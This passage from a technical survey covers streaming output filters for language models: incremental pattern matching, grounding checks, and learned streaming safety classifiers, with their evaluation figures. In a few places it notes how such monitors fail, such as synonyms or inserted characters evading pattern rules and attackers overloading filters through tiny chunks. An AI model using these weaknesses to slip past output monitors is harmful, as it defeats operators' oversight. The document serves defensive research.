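A system can also replace doubtful text before releasing it. In *Monitoring Decoding*, Chang, Cao and Lin (2025) check each small group of new tokens by comparing the probabilities that the model and a more knowledgeable reference model assign to them. If the reference model's probability is much lower, the system tries alternatives and keeps the best-scoring ones. The authors report improvements of 11.2% to 15.4% on three benchmarks for Llama-2-7B-chat, a small, older model. The method measures agreement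 with another model, so it could check grounding only if the reference model were given the documents.

### Grounding checks in commercial filters

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a check that scores each response separately for grounding in the sources and relevance to the user's question. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check blocks a response if either score falls below a threshold the operator sets. It counts any information that isn't in the sources as ungrounded, even if it is true. The sources can total up to 100,000 characters, and the response can have up to 5,000.

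The relevance check applies an "at least one" rule to the stream. One relevant chunk makes the whole response relevant, so the filter can't confirm that a response is irrelevant until it has processed the last chunk. AWS warns that a user may receive an entire response before the filter marks it as irrelevant.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to run its filters. By default, the filters hold back one or more chunks at a time and check them before release. In the other mode, the user receives each chunk immediately, and the filters can block only the chunks that come after a detected violation. Holding back a few chunks doesn't solve the relevance problem, because the relevant chunk may be the last one.

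Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a groundedness check that works only with streamed responses and is part of the filter for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud service. The service releases completed segments and stops when it finds content that the operator has chosen to filter. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the response goes through unfiltered with an error message in the accompanying data, so an application that relies on the check has to look for that message.

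Both companies' grounding checks compare the claims in a response with the supplied sources. They don't test whether each claim has a citation, so an operator needs a separate check to enforce Rule B.

A separate Microsoft service can also correct ungrounded text. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a summary gives a patient's name as Kevin when it is Jane in the source, and the service returns the sentence with the right name. On a stream, the operator must hold the sentence back until the correction arrives, or the reader will already have seen the wrong name.

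## Exact incremental checking with stored state

A filter can search a stream for an exact string without rereading the earlier text, and it reaches the same verdicts as it would by searching the full text each time. This requires only an ordinary string search, whereas checking whether a document supports a claim requires a learned model, which can misjudge.

### An automaton for one forbidden string

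Suppose the assistant must never print the PIN 4417, even inside a longer number. The filter only has to store how many of the PIN's first digits the text currently ends with, a number from 0 to 4. It updates this number after each character using the table below. This makes the filter a **finite automaton**, a device with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them.

| State | End of the text | If "4" comes next | If "1" comes next | If "7" comes next | If anything else comes next |
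|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no part of the PIN | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 441 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | (the PIN has appeared) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

State 4 leads only to itself because the violation is permanent. The filter **latches** the verdict, meaning it keeps reporting a violation for the rest of the stream.

Now the model writes "Ref 44417", which reaches the filter in two chunks, "Ref 444" and "17".

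| Chunk | Characters read | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Ref " | 0 |
| First | 4 | 1 |
| First | 4 | 2 |
| First | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |

The filter releases the first chunk and stores its current state, 2. It starts the second chunk from state 2, reaches state 4 at the "7" and withholds the chunk.

At the third "4", the table keeps the automaton in state 2, because "444" is not the beginning of the PIN but its last two characters, "44", are. A filter that went back to state 0 here would miss the PIN.

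One stored number is enough because every partial match extends a shorter one. If the text now ends in the first three characters of the PIN, it ended in the first two before the newest character arrived. The stored state gives the longest partial match, and any shorter one lies inside it, so the filter can find them all from the state and the PIN. The next state therefore depends only on the current state and the new character, so the state after any prefix is the same however the server splits the text into chunks.

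The Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, builds a single automaton for a list of strings. For 5,000 nine-digit patient numbers, the automaton has at most 45,001 states. The table is large, but the filter prepares it only once, and during a stream the filter still stores only the number of the current state.

### Regular expressions

Many forbidden patterns can match more than one string. A **regular expression** describes such a pattern using a notation for alternatives and repetition. For example, `Jane Roe.*diabetes` matches the name followed by the diagnosis on the same line, with any text between them. The `.` stands for any character except a line break, and the `*` for any number of repetitions.

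To check this pattern, the filter tracks how much of the name the latest characters match and whether the full name has appeared on the current line. If it has, the filter also tracks how much of "diabetes" the latest characters match. A line break resets all three. The filter needs the same amount of memory whether the gap between the name and "diabetes" is ten characters or ten thousand.

The general method represents the pattern as a finite number of positions, $m$. The text so far may fit the pattern in several ways, so the filter stores the set of positions a match could have reached. For each new character, it advances every position that allows the character, drops the others and adds the starting position, since a match can begin anywhere. The new set depends only on the old set and the new character, as with the PIN. Storing the set takes $m$ bits, one for each position.

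Engineers can also give every possible set its own state in a table, as for the PIN, but the table can become very large. For the pattern "X, then any 20 characters, then Y", the filter has to track which of the last 21 characters were X, so the table needs a state for each of $2^{21}$ (about two million) combinations, while storing only the current set takes a few bytes.

A filter that stores too few possible starting positions will miss matches. The manual for PCRE2, a regular expression library, gives an example with the pattern `1234|3789`, which matches either number. The text arrives in two chunks, "ABC123" and "7890", which together contain "3789". One of the library's functions can continue a partial match into the next chunk, but it stores only the attempt that began at the "1". That attempt fails at the "7", and the function has no record that another match could have begun at the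 "3". To find "3789", the program has to keep the old text and search again from a later starting point.

Other software avoids this problem by storing the complete state. Hyperscan, Intel's pattern-matching library, has a streaming mode that saves the state after each block of data and loads it for the next one. According to Intel's *Introduction to Hyperscan*, the final matches are the same however the data is split, and Hyperscan doesn't need to rescan past data or keep a fixed window of it. Intel's *Scanning for Patterns* adds that each stream uses a fixed amount of storage, set in advance, and that managing this storage slows the search slightly in some cases.

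Constrained decoding uses the same idea to control what a model writes. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that keeps the automaton's state from one token to the next. If the output has to be a decimal number and the model picks the token ".2", the automaton reads both characters and the software stores the resulting state. Because a token can begin in the middle of a pattern, the software also runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from every state in advance and indexes the results. A filter could use a similar index to process each token in one step. With the PIN automaton's five states and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the index would have 500,000 entries.

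### The cost of rereading

Suppose a filter checks a response of $n$ tokens after every $c$ tokens, and $c$ divides $n$. If it rereads the whole prefix each time, it processes

$$c + 2c + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+c)}{2c}$$

tokens in total. With stored state it processes $n$. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

| Tokens between checks | Number of checks | Tokens processed by rereading | Tokens processed with stored state |
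|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 50,500 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 10,500 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The number of tokens processed by rereading grows roughly with the square of the response's length. At 2,000 tokens with a check every 50, rereading processes 41,000 tokens, almost four times its earlier total, while the total for stored state doubles.

In an early version of the paper, Frost timed a filter that reread all the accumulated text for each new chunk. A single scan of a finished 16,384-character response took about 0.8 milliseconds. Checking the same response in eight-character chunks took 830 milliseconds, about 1,040 times as long, compared with the factor of 1,024.5 that the formula predicts. With 512-character chunks, checking took 13 milliseconds in total.

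Even 830 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to write 16,000 characters. The processing time matters more on a server that handles many streams at once. When Frost ran one, four and eight streams in parallel, the filter finished about 75 responses per second each time, so parallel streams did not increase throughput. Frost also warns that attackers could overload such a filter by prompting for very long answers that the server delivers in tiny chunks.

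Operators can reduce computation by checking less often. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes checks that run on the transcript of a spoken answer every 100 characters by default, and once more at the end. This means either holding text back for longer or releasing more of it unchecked than with more frequent checks. Stored state reduces computation without either drawback.

### When an overlap window is enough

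An overlap of eight characters is enough for Rule A's nine-digit numbers. In general, if no match is longer than $L$ characters, an overlap of $L-1$ characters is enough, because any match that ends in the new chunk has at least one character there and so at most $L-1$ characters in the earlier text. A shorter overlap misses an $L$-character match when only its last character falls in the new chunk.

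The same number is how much text a filter must hold back if no part of a forbidden string may reach the reader. vLLM does this for stop strings, which end the response when the model writes them. If the operator wants them kept out of the output, vLLM holds back one character fewer than the length of the longest stop string. *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, another library for language models, combines the two methods. It finds stop strings with an Aho–Corasick automaton and holds back as much text as the longest one contains, since anything older can't be part of a future match.

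The length $L$ must include any surrounding text that the pattern inspects. For example, a regular expression can require "123" directly before "abc" without including "123" in the match. These conditions can be nested, and the PCRE2 manual warns that a program can't always determine how many earlier characters to keep.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a filter with a fixed overlap. By default, it checks chunks of 200 tokens and carries over the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. Any pattern of up to 51 tokens therefore falls entirely within at least one check. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the filter processes 1,200 tokens, close to the 1,000 processed with stored state.

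No fixed overlap is long enough to catch every match of `Jane Roe.*diabetes`, because the model can write any amount of text between the name and the diagnosis. A filter with stored state needs only one extra bit, which records whether the name has appeared on the current line.

Frost's early version tested this on rules that forbid pairs of patterns. The tests placed 0, 64, 256 or 1,024 neutral characters between the two patterns and used chunks of 8 to 512 characters.

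| What the filter reads at each check | Forbidden pairs found, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The whole prefix | 128 |
| The new chunk and the previous 512 characters | 96 |
| The new chunk only | 38 |

The 512-character overlap missed 32 pairs, which is the number of tests with a 1,024-character gap. A pair with that gap cannot fit in the window even with the largest chunk.

### Frost's two-pattern rules

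Frost studied the filter of Bee, a product of the Singapore company HEOSSI. The filter's rules forbid pairs of patterns, in either order, because banning a single suspicious word would block too many harmless answers.

The reference check works on the accumulated text $P_i$, which includes everything up to and including chunk $i$. Before releasing chunk $i$, the filter searches all of $P_i$ for every pair. If no pair is complete, it releases the chunk. Otherwise, it withholds the chunk and everything after it. By then, the reader has received the first pattern of the pair, which may be harmful in itself.

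The use of this slow method in Frost's early version was deliberate. The company already had a scanner for finished responses, and running it on each prefix held streamed and unstreamed answers to the same rules. A faster matcher with stored state would be a second implementation of those rules, and the two could disagree in rare cases. The later version adds such a matcher, so the matcher's decisions must also be shown to be the same as the reference check's.

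The proof is by induction on the chunks. The monitor's stored state $S_i$ records which patterns have already occurred and how far every unfinished match has progressed.

1. Before the first chunk, both methods start from the empty text and neither has blocked anything.
2. Suppose that both have released the first $i-1$ chunks, and that $S_{i-1}$ is the state the matcher would reach by reading $P_{i-1}$ from the beginning. Reading chunk $i$ from $S_{i-1}$ then gives the state for $P_i$, because the matcher processes one character after another and cannot tell where a chunk begins.
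3. The state for $P_i$ determines whether each pattern occurs in $P_i$, so both methods find the same complete pairs and make the same decision about chunk $i$.
4. If both release the chunk, the assumption in step 2 holds for the next one. If both block it, the stream is over and there is nothing left to compare.

The argument holds for chunks of any length, as long as the filter processes them in order. If a server checks several chunks at once, it must not release a later one while it is still checking an earlier one.

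### Provisional and stable matches

Step 3 is harder for patterns that match only whole words. The sample code in OpenAI's guide bans the name "Dom" by searching for those three letters, so it would also stop an answer that contains "Domestic". Requiring a whole word prevents such false alarms, but the filter then needs the next character to determine whether the word has ended.

A match, like a verdict, is **provisional** if later text can undo it. Otherwise it is **stable**. In Frost's example, where "color" and "shape" may not both appear, a match for "color" at the end of the text is provisional until a space or a full stop makes it stable or an "s" removes it. The monitor decides as follows:

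| Newest chunk | Text so far | Match for "color" | Match for "shape" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | "color" | provisional | none | release |
| "s " | "colors " | none | none | release |
| "color " | "colors color " | stable | none | release |
| "shape" | "colors color shape" | stable | provisional | withhold |

The monitor latches only stable matches and recalculates provisional ones with each chunk.

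At the last chunk, however, the monitor blocks on a provisional match for "shape". If the model had written "d" next, the text would have been "colors color shaped", which the rule allows. The filter is therefore not transparent. The reference check also treats the end of the prefix as the end of a word, so it has the same fault and the equivalence theorem still holds.

The rule covers only whole words, so it is not monotone. For example, "color shape" breaks it, but "color shaped" satisfies it. By the earlier theorem on cutting filters, no filter that must decide on each chunk immediately can be both sound and transparent for this rule. Frost's filter is sound but blocks some acceptable answers.

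The verdict on a finished text also depends on where the server splits it into chunks. After "color ", the single chunk "shaped" passes, but the check blocks the text if the same word arrives as "shape" and "d". If every chunk has $c$ characters and the word is equally likely to start at any position in a chunk, the probability of a split right after "shape" is $1/c$, which is 1/8 for chunks of eight characters and 1/64 for chunks of 64.

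A filter can be both sound and transparent for this rule if it is allowed to hold back a little text. It holds the end of "shape" until the next character arrives or the response ends, and then applies the rule. The delay is usually one token.

Pattern-matching libraries differ in how they treat a word at the end of a chunk. PCRE2's "soft" mode treats the end of the chunk as the end of the word and reports a complete match, even though the next chunk could continue the word. Its "hard" mode treats the text as unfinished and reports a partial match. Hyperscan may not report the match until the next chunk arrives or the stream closes, so a filter that releases each chunk as soon as Hyperscan has scanned it without reporting a match can show the reader the word before the report arrives.

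Hard mode also reports some stable matches as partial. The pattern `ab+` matches an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, so the text "ab" already contains a match that no later text can undo. PCRE2 still reports it as partial, because another "b" would make the match longer. A filter that releases text after every partial match would therefore release "ab".

### Tests and timings

A proof about a method doesn't rule out errors in its implementation, so Frost also compared the monitor with stored state to the full rescan. The two programs agreed in all 101,653 production cases. Their timings for a response of 16,384 characters were more mixed.

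| Characters per chunk | Rereading the prefix | Stored state |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96.6 ms | 30.2 ms |
| 512 | 12.4 ms | 29.4 ms |

Stored state was about three times as fast as rereading with small chunks but less than half as fast with large ones. Its time barely changes with chunk size because it reads each character once. With 512-character chunks, rereading processes about 270,000 characters, over 16 times as many, but still takes less time. Frost's monitor therefore takes roughly 40 times as long per character as the rescan, probably because the rescan uses a highly optimised search library. At these speeds, the two methods would take equally long with chunks of about 200 characters. An operator who already checks in chunks larger than this would save no time by switching to this monitor, at least for responses of this length.

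These figures come from one company's evaluation of its own product. Frost, the founder and chief technology officer of HEOSSI, discloses these roles as a potential competing interest. The early version withheld the exact patterns and the code, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

The tests also measure only whether the filter follows its patterns, not whether the patterns detect harm. Frost's early version reports results on answers from AEGIS2.0, a public collection of labelled conversations. The filter's four rules flagged none of the 338 answers from conversations that human reviewers had judged safe, but also none of the 394 answers that a panel of language models had labelled unsafe. In a separate search of 13,114 training answers, the rules matched four, all of which explained how to defend against cyberattacks. A synonym or an inserted character in a model's output can also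 prevent a match. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small learned classifier that classifies text by meaning, caught 202 of the 394 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 28 of the 338 safe ones.

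## Learned classifiers on unfinished text

A learned classifier, such as the Llama Guard model in Frost's comparison, is a neural network trained on labelled examples. It gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter acts when the score reaches a threshold. On a stream, the classifier gives a new score as each piece arrives, and the score can fall as well as rise.

### Why the score can fall

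Suppose the operator forbids instructions for building a bomb. This is a disclosure rule, so every violation is permanent. A perfect detector would score the text 0 until the instructions appeared and 1 from then on.

Real classifiers misread text, so their scores can fall as more of it arrives. A classifier might give "Mix the powder with water and leave it overnight" a score of 0.6, because the sentence could come from a dangerous recipe. If the next sentence is "The plaster will be hard by morning," the score drops, even though the text met the rule throughout. Training usually doesn't prevent such drops, because it compares the score at each position with a label and doesn't require each score to be at least as high as the last.

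Scores also fall because many classifiers estimate where a response is heading. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". This prefix contains no instructions, but many of its continuations would. If the model goes on with "understand why I can't help with that", a good classifier's estimate of harm falls sharply.

Even a perfect forecast has to behave this way. Let $f_t$ be the probability, given the prompt $x$ and the prefix $y_{\le t}$, that the finished response will break the rule. Then

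$$f_t = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}\,].$$

The current forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability of each next token. If some next tokens raise the forecast, others must lower it. For example, suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the model has a 60% chance of producing a token that raises it to 0.95. The other possible tokens must then lower it to 0.325 on average.

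### Already in violation, or likely to end in violation

A classifier can classify the text so far or predict whether the finished text will break the rule. The two results can differ because later text can either introduce a violation or bring the response back within the rule.

| Text so far | Rule | Already in violation? | Likely to end in violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For patient 412905738 | No patient numbers (Rule A) | Yes | Certain |
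| The usual adult dose is 400 mg | Every dose has a citation (Rule B) | Yes | No, if the model usually adds citations |
| To build a bomb, first you must | No bomb-making instructions | No | Yes, unless the model usually refuses |
| The usual adult dose is | Every dose has a citation (Rule B) | No | No, if the model usually adds citations |

If a rule is monotone, text that already violates it will still violate it when finished, so the two questions differ only before the violation occurs. A forecast lets the filter act in that period, before the reader has received anything harmful.

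A filter that acts on a forecast also stops some responses that would have turned out acceptable. If the forecast probability of a violation is exact and the filter stops a response whenever it reaches 0.7, up to 30% of the stopped responses would have met the rule. The operator can't tell from the logs which ones, because the filter ended them before they were finished. To measure how often this happens, the operator has to let the model finish a sample of stopped responses without showing them to the reader.

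### Classifiers trained on finished responses

The simplest streaming classifier is one trained on finished responses and run on every prefix. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* with four language models they had trained to classify finished responses as harmful or benign. On prefixes, they counted a response as harmful once the classifier had flagged $k$ of its tokens, and they chose the best $k$ from 1 to 10 on separate data. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

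| Base model | Macro F1, finished text | Macro F1, prefixes | Benign responses flagged, finished text | Benign responses flagged, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

Most of the loss comes from false alarms. Three of the four classifiers caught slightly more of the harmful responses on prefixes than on finished text, but all four flagged far more of the benign ones.

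One reason classifiers make mistakes on unfinished text is that it differs from their training data. A finished response has a conclusion, and often a caveat or a refusal that determines how to read the rest. A prefix may stop at "Antibiotics cure the flu" when the next words are "is a common myth". A classifier trained only on complete texts classifies the fragment as if it were the whole answer.

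Another cause is that a check on every prefix has hundreds of chances per response to raise a false alarm, while a check on finished text has only one. But this can't explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier specifically for prefixes, and it flagged only 2.3% of benign responses even though it too gave a verdict at every token.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier for finished text already tracks risk internally as it reads, so it needs no retraining on token labels. The method breaks the classifier's internal activations down into separate features, picks those that differ most between safe and unsafe examples, typically 32, and uses their weighted sum as the score for each token. On three sets of labelled responses, it averaged an F1 of 84.3, against 77.0 for the best trained streaming classifier in the comparison.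 The lead comes entirely from one set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. On the other two sets, the same trained classifier averaged about 1.6 points higher.

### Labels for single tokens

Li and colleagues trained the Streaming Content Monitor to classify prefixes. Training it requires a label for each token, but it is hard to say which word makes a paragraph harmful. They tried asking a strong language model to mark the harmful words, and also compared how likely a censored and an uncensored model were to write each word. Neither method gave reasonable labels when they checked them by hand.

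FineHarm is a collection of about 29,000 prompts and responses with word-level labels based on a grammatical shortcut. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or benign. In harmful sentences, every noun, verb and adjective then counts as harmful, and every other word as benign. In "Take a double dose every night", the harmful words would be "take", "double", "dose" and "night". About a third of the words in harmful responses are labelled harmful.

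These labels don't show whether the prefix breaks a rule. They switch back and forth within a sentence, whereas a permanent violation would make every later label harmful. They also depend on later words, so "Take" is labeled harmful even though the sentence could still have become "Take one tablet with water." The monitor therefore learns partly to predict the rest of the sentence.

During training, a second component predicts from the last token whether the whole response is harmful. Let $c_{\text{hol}}$ be its score and $c_{\text{tok}}$ the highest score of any single token. The training objective includes the term

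$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\,(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}),$$

which is large when the response as a whole looks harmful but no token does. Without this term, macro F1 fell by between 0.9 and 5.4 points, depending on the size of the model. The second component isn't used on live streams.

The three versions of the monitor reached macro F1 scores of 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5. Li and colleagues summarise this as a score above 0.95 from only the first 18% of tokens on average, which combines two separate measurements. The F1 score is for the verdict after the stream has ended, and the monitor can pass a benign response only after reading all of it. The 18% is the average point at which the monitor stopped harmful responses. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

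The scores also come from test data that Li and colleagues labelled in the same way as the training data. The 7-billion-parameter monitor's F1 for unsafe responses averaged 74.5 on the three outside sets that Fang and colleagues used, compared with 97.2 for harmful responses in FineHarm. Fang and colleagues also had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The monitor tended to stop well before that token, so part of its speed may come from stopping responses before they become unsafe.

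### The first unsafe token

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, took a different approach in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Its streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, learns to detect the first token at which a response becomes unsafe. To find that token in a training response labelled unsafe, the developers test each prefix in two ways:

1. Several language models continue the prefix, and a classifier for finished text judges each completed response. At least 85% of the $k$ continuations must come out unsafe or "controversial", a middle category for content on which policies differ:
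$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{continuation } j \text{ is unsafe or controversial}] \ge 0.85.$$
2. A large language model reads the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next, and must find it unsafe as it stands.

The first token that passes both tests is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and all earlier tokens count as safe. The developers chose 85% because the resulting labels agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

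The continuation test approximates a search for the first bad prefix. A true bad prefix has no acceptable continuation, but the test samples only a few likely continuations and accepts a boundary even if 15% of them are safe.

On its own, the continuation test would also mark harmless text. After "To build a bomb, first you must", the sampled models might nearly always go on to give instructions, but the second test rejects that boundary because the prefix contains none yet. The continuation test excludes violations that later text usually repairs. If the same procedure were applied to Rule B, "The usual adult dose is 400 mg" would count as a violation under the second test, but the continuation test would reject the boundary if most continuations added a citation. The labels therefore describe text that already violates a rule and will probably continue to.

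To measure how quickly the classifier reacts, the developers asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in each response. They chose sentences because people rarely agree on a single token. The classifier's first alarm fell within the marked sentence in about 86% of 813 responses. In another 569 samples, which included a model's private reasoning before the answer, the classifier detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

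The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 responses, as Kavumba and colleagues report. A filter that raised an alarm at the start of every response would therefore score about 91%. It would also block every safe response, but the test contains only unsafe ones, so these errors would not lower its score.

### A forecast of future harm

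Kavumba and colleagues keep the sampled continuations but drop the boundary. Their classifier, StreamGuard, learns to predict the average harm of the continuations. For a prefix $y_{\le t}$, they sample $M$ continuations $\tilde y^{(m)}$ and have a judge $\mathcal{O}$ score each completed response from 0 to 1. The training target is

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\big(x,\; y_{\le t}\,\tilde y^{(m)}\big).$$

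In the main version, four language models each generate four continuations, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard judges them. Once the response is complete, there is nothing left to forecast, so the target is the response's own label.

Training a forecast takes less compute if every prefix is given the label of the finished response. According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) were trained this way. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever the response ends badly. The problem is less serious with enough data, because the same openings also occur in safe responses. A classifier trained with the usual loss then learns the share of responses with each opening that end badly, which is also a forecast. But each final label shows only one outcome, so it is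 a noisy target. The average label of 16 independent continuations would have a sixteenth of the variance.

On six English sets of labelled responses, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9. Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size averaged 80.4 in its strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.0, so StreamGuard led the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream by only 0.9 points.

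StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the 813 unsafe responses, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% on time. A flag is on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, so a flag at the first word always counts, however little harm the text contains. Kavumba and colleagues tested for excessive blocking with safe answers to questions that sound dangerous. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of these answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%.

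They also varied how they combined the scores of the continuations, which shows the price of earlier warnings.

| Target for a prefix | On time, unsafe responses | Safe answers flagged | Average F1 on six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 4.1% | 80.9 |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Score of the most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 6.8% | 79.0 |

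If the target is the least harmful continuation, a prefix counts as dangerous only when every sampled continuation is harmful. This comes closest to the definition of a bad prefix. One harmful continuation is enough if the target is the most harmful one. The second target catches more harm in time but flags about two-thirds more safe answers than the first.

A forecast also depends on which model is expected to write the rest of the response. When a Llama model alone wrote the continuations, the classifier flagged 93.8% of unsafe responses on time and wrongly flagged 5.2% of safe ones. With a Qwen model alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. If an operator's model refuses more often than the models that wrote the continuations, the forecasts are therefore likely to be too high.

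### Verdicts at the ends of sentences

Yu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having SentGuard give a verdict only at the end of each sentence. A 1,000-token response with 20-token sentences then gets 50 verdicts instead of 1,000, which leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. Sentence labels are also easier to obtain than token labels.

When a rule applies to the whole text, a later sentence can reverse the verdict, so a sentence-level classifier still has to be trained either to judge the text so far or to predict the rest.

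### A classifier that judged the prompt

A classifier that reads the prompt along with the response may learn to predict a dangerous response from a dangerous prompt, and give little weight to the response itself.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham (2026) found that the first version of their streaming classifier could learn most of its training labels from the prompt alone. They had trained it on 478,532 responses, in which each unsafe response was labelled safe until the harm began and unsafe from there on. But in 97.8% of the unsafe responses, the harm began at the first token.

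They tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

| Classifier's alarms | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only on the harmful response | 13.9% |
| On both | 45.8% |
| On neither | 40.4% |
| Only on the safe response | 0% |

The classifier never raised an alarm on only the safe response of a pair, as one that read the responses but made mistakes sometimes would. This suggests that it relied on what the two responses had in common. On the harmful responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. A test of promptness that doesn't penalise early alarms would have counted them all as successes.

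To correct the problem, Lenin and colleagues created 106,043 new training responses based on the classifier's mistakes, pairing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe answers began with safe text. The same language model wrote both answers in a pair, because otherwise the classifier could tell them apart by style. An earlier attempt used different writers for the two answers. It raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 13.9% to 88%, but raised average F1 on the six public sets by only 0.16 points.

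Averaging the weights of the original and retrained classifiers then raised F1 on the six sets from 72.8 to 83.6, but lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the retrained classifier detected 72.6% of the harm that began partway through a response, compared with 47.6% for the averaged one, but its F1 was lower (76.3 against 81.0). F1 on these sets doesn't measure whether a classifier stops at the right moment, so the version with the best F1 can be the worse choice for a stream.

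### Comparing the streaming classifiers

The developers of all three newer systems report results on the same six English sets.

| Classifier | Parameters | Trained to predict | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 0.6 billion | Whether the first unsafe token has appeared | 78.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 4 billion | The same | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 8 billion | The same | 80.4 |
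| StreamGuard | 8 billion | Average harm of likely continuations | 81.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Whether the harm has begun | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict (finished text only) | 8 billion | Whether the whole response is unsafe | 83.6 |

HaloGuard 2.0 has the highest score of the streaming classifiers, although it is far smaller than most of them. Its developers, Lenin and colleagues, ran the evaluation themselves and chose its two thresholds on the same six sets they tested it on. When they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, the score was 83.3. The classifier still had another advantage in that test, because its new training responses were modelled partly on the classifier's errors on these sets, although the test responses themselves were excluded. Lenin and colleagues also left StreamGuard out of their comparison.

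Error rates varied widely between the sets, which the averages don't show. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest and flagged 27% of the safe ones in Aegis 2.0. Across all six sets combined, it missed 19.5% of the harmful responses and flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. The false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations is probably lower, because these sets contain many borderline cases, but 14% would be too high for a product.

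### How false alarms accumulate

A filter needs a rule for turning the stream of scores into a decision to stop. The simplest rule stops at the first score $s_t$ that reaches a threshold $\theta$. This amounts to comparing the threshold with the highest score so far:

$$\max_{i \le t} s_i \ge \theta.$$

The rule latches, meaning that once triggered, it stays triggered, because the highest score so far can never fall. Latching is right for a monotone rule with a perfect detector, because the violation is also permanent. With a learned classifier, latching also makes a momentary mistake permanent. If the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier scores the line about powder and water at 0.6, the filter ends the answer before the plaster is mentioned.

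Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a safe token with probability $q$, independently each time. The probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 9.5%. To keep it at 1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.001% per token.

Errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, because the classifier reads almost the same text each time. However strongly the errors depend on each other, the probability of a false alarm in a response can't exceed $nq$, which is 10% here, so independence is close to the worst case. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens on average, the same rate per token affects only about 0.5% of responses. An operator therefore can't calculate the false-alarm rate per response from the rate per token and has to measure it on whole responses.

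An exact forecast would not have this problem. If the filter stops a response when $f_t$ reaches $\theta$, at least a share $\theta$ of the stopped responses would have broken the rule. If a share $\pi$ of responses would break the rule, the filter can stop at most a share $\pi/\theta$ of all responses, however long they are. With $\pi = 1\%$ and $\theta = 0.9$, it stops at most 1.1% of all responses and wrongly stops at most 0.11%. False alarms accumulate beyond this bound only because real scores are not exact probabilities.

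### Requiring more than one high score

One remedy is to ignore isolated spikes. Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only if two tokens in a row are flagged, which engineers call debouncing:

$$\min(s_{t-1}, s_t) \ge \theta.$$

Kavumba and colleagues use the same rule for StreamGuard. If errors were independent, the rule would cut the 9.5% in the example to about 0.001%. But if half of all false flags are followed by another, the probability can still be as high as 5%.

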